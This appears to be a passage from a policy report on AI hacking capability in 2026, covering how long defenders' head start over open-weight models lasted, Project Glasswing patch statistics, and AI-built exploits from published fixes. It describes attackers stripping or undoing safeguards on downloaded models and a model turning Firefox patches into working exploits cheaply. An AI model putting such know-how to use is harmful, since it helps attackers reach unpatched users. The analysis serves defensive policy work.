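The tests also cover a limited range of conditions. ExploitBench includes only flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. AISI's simulated networks have no staff watching for intruders, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. Two models with the same score on such a network could perform very differently against a well-defended bank.

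CAISI also switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but most attackers have to use those models with the safeguards on. An attacker may therefore get more help from an open-weight model that is several months behind than from a better closed model whose safeguards block the request.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

An average lag doesn't tell us how long a particular head start lasted. For Mythos Preview, the dates are fairly clear.

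| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and restricts it to chosen defenders | 0 |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 to the public, with safeguards | 16 |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 but holds back its weights | 129 |
| About 28 August | Z.ai publishes the weights | 143 |
| 29 September | Anthropic reports that attackers now have a similar model | 175 |

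How soon a closed rival caught up with Anthropic's Mythos Preview depends on whether GPT-5.5 counts as its equal. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of the hacking puzzles and Mythos Preview 65.6%, but on ExploitBench GPT-5.5 scored only 40.7%, against 57.2% for Mythos Preview. The two were close on another test, The Last Ones, until a later version of Mythos Preview pulled ahead. GPT-5.5 was close enough to show that Anthropic had no lasting technical lead, but it was clearly worse at building exploits, the ability that had worried Anthropic most.

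GLM-5.3 came closer to Mythos Preview at building working exploits. In Anthropic's tests, the open-weight model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). If the attempts were independent, chance alone would often produce a difference of six. Their ExploitBench scores were also close, with Z.ai reporting 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and CAISI reporting 57.2% for Mythos Preview, although the two organizations ran the test differently. GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak, so its release gave attackers most of Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits.

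Closed models of Mythos Preview's class became generally available between these two events, probably in July or early August. On 23 June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By 12 August, when UK AISI / CAISI last updated their report on Kimi K3, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones. The most capable succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts, as often as the later version of Mythos Preview. Amodei's statement that Anthropic held Mythos back for four months also points to early August, if he was counting from the April announcement.

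### How long the head start lasted

The head start against closed rivals was 16 days if GPT-5.5 counts as an equal, and up to about four months if an equal must be as good at building exploits. The head start against open-weight models was 143 days, or just under five months.

The open-weight figure better measures defenders' head start because of the safeguards on GPT-5.5. Some attackers may have bypassed those safeguards or used a weaker model that was good enough, which would have shortened the head start against them. The head start could have been a little longer for any partner that received Mythos Preview before the announcement.

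*The Oracle's Gambit* implies that shipping a patch and getting users to install it takes an average of 19 weeks in total, which just fits into the five-month head start of 20 weeks. A partner that started on a flaw in April could expect to finish in time, but one that started in June could not. These averages are rough, but they suggest that the delay was long enough to help if partners started early. A head start of 16 days would have been too short for almost everything except urgent repairs.

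The weights arrived sooner than Anthropic's shortest estimate of six months, partly because Z.ai reused GLM-5.2's base model for GLM-5.3 instead of training a new one. All of GLM-5.3's gains came from post-training, the later stage in which a developer trains a model on particular kinds of task. In two months, Z.ai raised the ExploitBench score from 24.4% to 54.4%, and it says hacking ability grew faster than it had expected.

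This makes Toner's worry about sudden improvements to already downloaded models more concrete, because Z.ai started from a base model it had already used for a public release. Few others have Z.ai's computing power and training tasks, but a developer can't assume that the next open-weight equivalent will require a new generation of models.

### Z.ai's two weeks

Z.ai said it needed the two weeks to test GLM-5.3 and strengthen its safeguards. KrASIA reports that, in the meantime, the company limited the most sensitive features to selected partners and verified users. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said this was the first time, to their knowledge, that a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights.

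The delay could do little to make the weights themselves safer. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* lists the protections Z.ai said it had added: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training the model to reject malicious tasks. Attackers who download the model can leave out the screening and monitoring, and can often undo the training easily, as AISI explains. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it couldn't control how people modified or used the model after release.

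Two weeks was also a short head start. Some defenders could already use Mythos Preview or OpenAI's permissive models, which were about as good, so exclusive access to GLM-5.3 mattered mainly to partners without access to those models. In two weeks, those partners could find flaws but would rarely have finished repairing them and getting users to install the fixes. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. This is useful, but Z.ai could have done it without withholding the weights, or started months earlier with GLM-5.2.

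Everyone else at least got two weeks' warning, along with test scores showing what the model could do. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) shows that attackers can use GLM-5.3 to turn published fixes into working exploits, so a software company had good reason to use the warning to speed up its updates.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. A longer delay by Z.ai might have helped defenders more than a longer delay by Anthropic. By August, attackers' access to an open-weight equivalent depended on Z.ai. Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model that AISI and CAISI had tested by July, scored only about 32% on ExploitBench. If no other developer was about to publish a similar model, each extra week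 would have given defenders who already had Mythos Preview more time to finish their repairs.

### Delaying training instead

Anthropic announced a six-week delay on 30 November 2026. Ortutay reports that it applies to the training of the company's next model, while Johnson reports that it applies to a release. In December the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is about a twentieth of the delay, presumably because other developers are still training models and could reach those capabilities first. Amodei said that Anthropic might wait longer if its safety and security work wasn't good enough by January. Johnson reports that Amodei also wanted to nudge other companies towards a larger halt.

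The estimate is about training and doesn't measure how much time a release delay gives defenders. Delaying training can even shorten their head start. Suppose an open-weight equivalent would appear five months after defenders first got a new closed model. If the closed developer starts training six weeks late and the open-weight developer keeps to its schedule, defenders get the closed model six weeks later and have only about three and a half months before attackers get the equivalent. If the open-weight developer were training its model on the closed model's answers, it would have to wait too, and defenders would lose less time.

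## What defenders did with early access to vulnerability-finding models in 2026

The first partners in Project Glasswing had access to Claude Mythos Preview for almost five months before attackers could download a similar model. The value of that head start depends on how many flaws the partners fixed in that time and how many users installed the fixes.

Software repair is the most favorable test for supporters of release delays, because a correct patch keeps working whichever model attackers use next. The project also had favorable conditions, since Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and its partners' software runs most of the world's computers and phones. If early access achieved little here, it is unlikely to achieve more elsewhere.

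The test depends on the patches being correct. Research by the security companies 1Password and Veracode, cited in The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), found that AI-written patches can introduce new security risks.

### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

Finding a flaw does not protect anyone by itself. In open-source software, according to the security firm SRLabs, the maintainers have to accept the report, fix the code and release the fixed version. Then everyone who uses the software, or has built it into their own product, has to adopt that version.

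Findings from an AI model need an extra step at the start, because some of the flaws it reports aren't real or don't matter. Anthropic has engaged six outside security firms to check what its models find in open-source code. They reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report for the maintainers. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

| Step | Open-source findings |
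|---|---|
| Claude models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside firm reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirmed that it was real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers replied | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a fix | 629 |
| Users installed the fix | Unknown |

Anthropic sent maintainers 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly, without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Only 1,862 of the confirmed findings had reached them. Some of the remaining confirmed findings were duplicates, but Anthropic says it had not yet reported many real flaws because it lacked the capacity.

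The review and fixing steps held up the most findings. The firms had reviewed only about one in six possible flaws, and there was only one fix for every six reports that maintainers had answered.

Writing a patch is fairly quick by comparison. In May, Anthropic said that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only the flaws maintainers had already patched, which may have been the easier ones. Much of the delay comes before anyone reads the report, or after the patch is released, while users put off updating. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

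More access to the model does little to shorten either delay. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview but only $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations, although open-source projects had plenty of findings and too few people to handle them. The credits did help with some repairs, since many partners were using the model to write patches by June. That month, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the fixes to users.

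### The first results

On 22 May, about six weeks after the launch, Anthropic reported that it and roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

The best evidence of repairs came from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Using Mythos Preview, Mozilla's developers fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found less than a tenth as many in Firefox 148. Mozilla finished these repairs more than three months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, so Firefox users had plenty of time to update.

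*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that some of these flaws were ways out of the sandbox, the closed-off part of the browser that handles websites' content. An attacker could use them only after breaking into the sandbox with a different flaw, so they would not have let an attacker take over a computer on their own. Fixing them still helps, because an attack that needs several flaws fails if any one of them is fixed.

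Repairs to open-source software went much more slowly. Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of its open-source findings as serious, and reviewers had checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed 91% as real, but only 62% as both real and serious. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many reports were recent, and the industry's usual deadline is 90 days. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the count probably missed some patches. Finally, maintainers already had more reports than they could handle.

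The reports are no longer so recent, and most still have no known fix. In May, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws of all severities, or 6%, according to dashboard figures quoted in a message on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026). By November they had patched 629 of 5,087, or 12%. In those five months, maintainers received about 150 new reports a week and released about 23 fixes a week. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the 4,458 reports with no known fix, though they may have fixed some of those without announcing it, and others are false alarms or too minor to fix.

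The security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the May results. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he wrote that "almost none" of the flaws had been patched and complained that Anthropic refused to release details. Publishing the details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers, but Anthropic could still publish how many flaws its partners have fixed, and when.

Companies can patch flaws faster when they own the code, because they don't have to wait for volunteers to read a report. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and suggests fixes, its customers patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7. They didn't need early access, because Opus 4.7 was already public.

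### 129,000 flaws and 217 fixes

In October, Anthropic announced that its partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that its own open-source scanning had found another 5,500 by October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). More than 33,000 of them had so far been rated critical or high.

A month later, VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, gave a far gloomier assessment. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compared the 37,966 findings on the dashboard with the 217 fixes in Anthropic's ledger, a public register of individual findings. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity wrote that this looked like "a staggering failure".

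These figures don't contradict each other, because they measure different things:

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 129,000 | Flaws that surveyed partners verified from April to July | Other partners' flaws, and whether anyone fixed them |
| 37,966 | Possible flaws that Claude models flagged in open-source code | Partners' own code, and whether the flaws are real |
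| 629 | Reported open-source flaws for which maintainers released a fix | Partners' repairs to their own code |
| 217 | Ledger entries marked "fixed" | The other 412 fixes on the dashboard |

VulnCheck's figures cover only Anthropic's open-source work, which produced about 4% of the verified flaws in the October announcement. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that they would not include a flaw that Microsoft or Cisco found in its own software and quietly patched. VulnCheck may be right that fixes have stalled in open-source projects, but its figures don't show how the other partners did.

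Comparing the 629 released fixes with the 5,087 reports gives a fix rate of 12%. This makes more sense than dividing 217 by 37,966, which gives 0.6%. That rate is misleadingly low even for open-source software, because nobody has checked most of the 37,966 findings and maintainers can't respond to reports they haven't received.

The number 217 is also too low. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) counts another 4,866 flaws in the ledger that maintainers know about but that aren't marked as fixed. The two groups total 5,083, almost exactly the number of reports on the dashboard, so the other 412 fixes are probably among those 4,866 entries. Anthropic updates the ledger only in occasional large batches, as VulnCheck noted in September, so it is a poor guide to recent progress.

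VulnCheck also seems to have misread the duplicates. The ledger listed 1,654 in November, which Garrity took as a sign that other people were finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic's findings waited. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. If the flaw was already known, Anthropic marks the finding as withdrawn instead. It had withdrawn 419 findings, for this and other reasons.

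Other people had already found and fixed some of the flaws Anthropic reported, so early access to Mythos Preview did not lead to those repairs. In June, VulnCheck identified several cases in which a patch was older than Anthropic's report. Similarly, the security company AISLE had found a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it.

VulnCheck is more convincing about the work Anthropic has passed on to maintainers. In October, Anthropic said it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. It had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for them. It also launched a service that scans a project on request and leaves its maintainers to check the results. By November, the maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, had published 34 of Anthropic's reports. They had decided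 that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and that six were minor ones, and they hadn't yet assessed the other nine.

This is much worse than the 94% accuracy on Anthropic's dashboard, but that figure covers only the 17% of findings that outside firms reviewed. It also counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers decide aren't worth fixing. Curl may be an unusually hard case, since many years of heavy testing may have left few serious flaws to find.

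False alarms can slow the repair of real flaws because somebody has to investigate each one. Even before the October launch, curl's lead developer had said that security reports to the project had doubled in a year, according to the Atlantic Council. Since 26 October, curl's maintainers have accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, citing an "avalanche" of reports. This saves them work, but it also lets attackers read the reports.

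Checking findings carefully before reporting them appears to help. Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted scanning service that confirms every finding and sends maintainers evidence they can reproduce. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them, more than six times Anthropic's rate. However, Cornelißen has an interest in publicising this, and nobody knows whether the method would work for thousands of reports.

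The two main parties to the dispute also have commercial interests. Anthropic published the figure of 129,000, which outsiders can't check, while expanding a programme for security customers. It expects the true impact to be at least five times higher because it surveyed only some of its partners. That estimate could be too high if the surveyed partners were the most active. VulnCheck ended its critical article with an advertisement for its own products.

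Some independent evidence suggests that large companies repaired more flaws. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity flaws that 21 major organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Mozilla, added to the standard public catalogue. In June 2026, they added more than 3.5 times as many as in any month before the Mythos announcement.

Companies usually publish a flaw in their own product once they have a fix, so many of these entries probably describe flaws that had been fixed. Users also had time to install fixes released in June before GLM-5.3's weights came out. Some of the increase may reflect greater interest in looking for flaws, and OpenAI's models were also finding them. The catalogue is still better evidence than Anthropic's survey because anyone can check it.

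### Attacks built from published fixes

Open-source projects such as Firefox often publish code changes before they ship the next version. Exploiting this delay, known as the patch gap, used to take time and expert skill.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), a study by Epoch AI researchers, reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 exploited all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each time, the model used fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, and produced a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer. The computing cost about $1,000 per version. Each attempt was limited to 48 hours, and the fastest took 12.

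The first success was much more expensive. The researchers spent over $100,000 on the Firefox project, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment. They spent about as much on Chrome, where similar attacks failed. They don't consider that failure strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a more capable open-weight model might succeed.

The withheld model could do similar work months earlier. In June, Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reported that Mythos Preview had built working attacks from eight of 18 Firefox patches. It also built eight from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April without effective safeguards, attackers could have started exploiting patch gaps then, which is one of the better arguments for the delay.

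The patch gap makes the timing of repairs important. An attacker who gets GLM-5.3 in late August gains nothing from reading a fix that maintainers published in May and users installed by July. If maintainers publish the fix in October instead, the attacker may have a working exploit before users have the update. Up to 4,458 of the open-source reports were still open in November, so any fixes for them will come after the head start has ended.

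Suppose a fix becomes visible just after one weekly update and reaches users in the next. An attacker who needs two days to build an exploit has five days to use it, and one who needs 12 hours has six and a half. If the developer shipped updates every two days, the slower attacker would have no time to use the exploit, but the faster one would still have a day and a half.

Firefox and Chrome both ship updates every week. Ament and colleagues recommend getting fixes to users faster, keeping them private until they are ready to ship, and publishing them separately if an attacker could combine the flaws. These steps don't require early access to a model, and a longer release delay can't replace them because every new fix opens another gap before it reaches users.

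In the attacks on the most recent Firefox versions, GLM-5.3 also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which patched it on 27 October. Either the flaw remained after Mozilla's search with Mythos Preview, or it entered the code later. In both cases, fixing 271 flaws in the spring had not made Firefox safe by the autumn, though the October patch should make further attacks of this kind harder.

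### The rise in attacks

Earlier in the year, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. On 24 November, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

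The attackers were using tools designed for authorised security testing, which let an AI model search for weaknesses and try to exploit them with little human help. They ran these tools with cheap open-weight models, or with other models they bought access to from illegal resellers. Attackers reportedly used one of the tools, Artex, to break into the European Commission's systems in October. The FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

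The timing fits the head start having ended, since GLM-5.3's weights had come out in late August. But the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Its examples included a forgotten access key and an unprotected interface to a company's data. The attackers' advantage was an AI tool that could find such mistakes in minutes, try everything, and run cheaply against many targets.

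Patches from Project Glasswing can't protect an organisation that leaves a key where anyone can find it. Organisations could have fixed this kind of weakness at any time in the previous ten years, without Mythos Preview. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. A release delay could have helped them only by giving them a reason to fix these weaknesses sooner. Toner's proposals for using an adaptation buffer, such as warning the operators of essential services and planning for recovery, address this problem better than early access does.

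The NCSC's findings don't show that Glasswing's repairs were unnecessary. Attackers may have relied on old weaknesses because defenders had already fixed the new ones, or because the old ones were easier to exploit. The NCSC may also have seen mostly the clumsier attacks. It described the AI tools as noisy and easy to detect, but warned that future ones might not be.

VulnCheck's data on exploited flaws are ambiguous for the same reason. It linked 442 entries in the public catalogue to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. This could mean that the danger was exaggerated, as VulnCheck argues, or that defenders repaired the flaws in time.

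By December, some AI models were much more capable than Mythos Preview. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told organisations to reassess their risk. Two models had just solved the hardest simulated network AISI had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours. Few of the defenders described here could patch that quickly, even with months of warning.

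### How much of this was due to the delay

Nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, or to nobody. To credit the delay with preventing harm, we would need to know that defenders found flaws they would otherwise have missed and fixed them before attackers had a similar model, and that attackers would otherwise have exploited those flaws.

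There is fairly good evidence that Mythos Preview helped defenders find more flaws. Mozilla found over ten times as many with it as with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. It is harder to tell how much Mythos Preview helped with open-source software, because the dashboard combines its findings with those of other Claude models, including some from as early as November 2025.

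Mozilla clearly fixed its flaws in time, but the record for other defenders is less clear. Open-source maintainers had at least 202 fixes when VulnCheck checked the ledger in early September, and presumably fewer than the 629 they had by November. A few hundred fixes to important software are useful, but reviewers had confirmed 6,009 flaws. For most of the large companies we don't know, because the October total counts flaws found rather than flaws fixed.

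The least evidence is available on what attackers would have done. Many of the flaws would never have been useful to them, so Lambert may be right that an open release in April would not have caused a catastrophe. But an attacker needs only a few useful flaws, and Epoch AI's experiment shows that a model of this class can turn them into working attacks for about $1,000.

If everyone had received the model in April, instead of a limited group, thousands more companies could have scanned their own code. Some might have fixed it quickly, as Claude Security's customers did. But attackers would have had the same model. An open release would probably have helped companies with large security teams and hurt projects that depend on volunteers, who were already short of time.

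The two groups of Glasswing partners could provide a partial comparison. The first group joined in April, 143 days before GLM-5.3's weights were released. Anthropic added about 150 organisations on 2 June, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, giving them at most 87 days. If a longer head start helps, the first group should have fixed more of its serious flaws by late August and suffered fewer successful attacks in the autumn.

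The comparison would have to allow for the differences between software companies and hospitals or water suppliers, which may run old equipment they can't easily update. It would also need the dates when each partner fixed its flaws and when its users installed the fixes. Anthropic and its partners could publish the totals without revealing any unfixed flaws.
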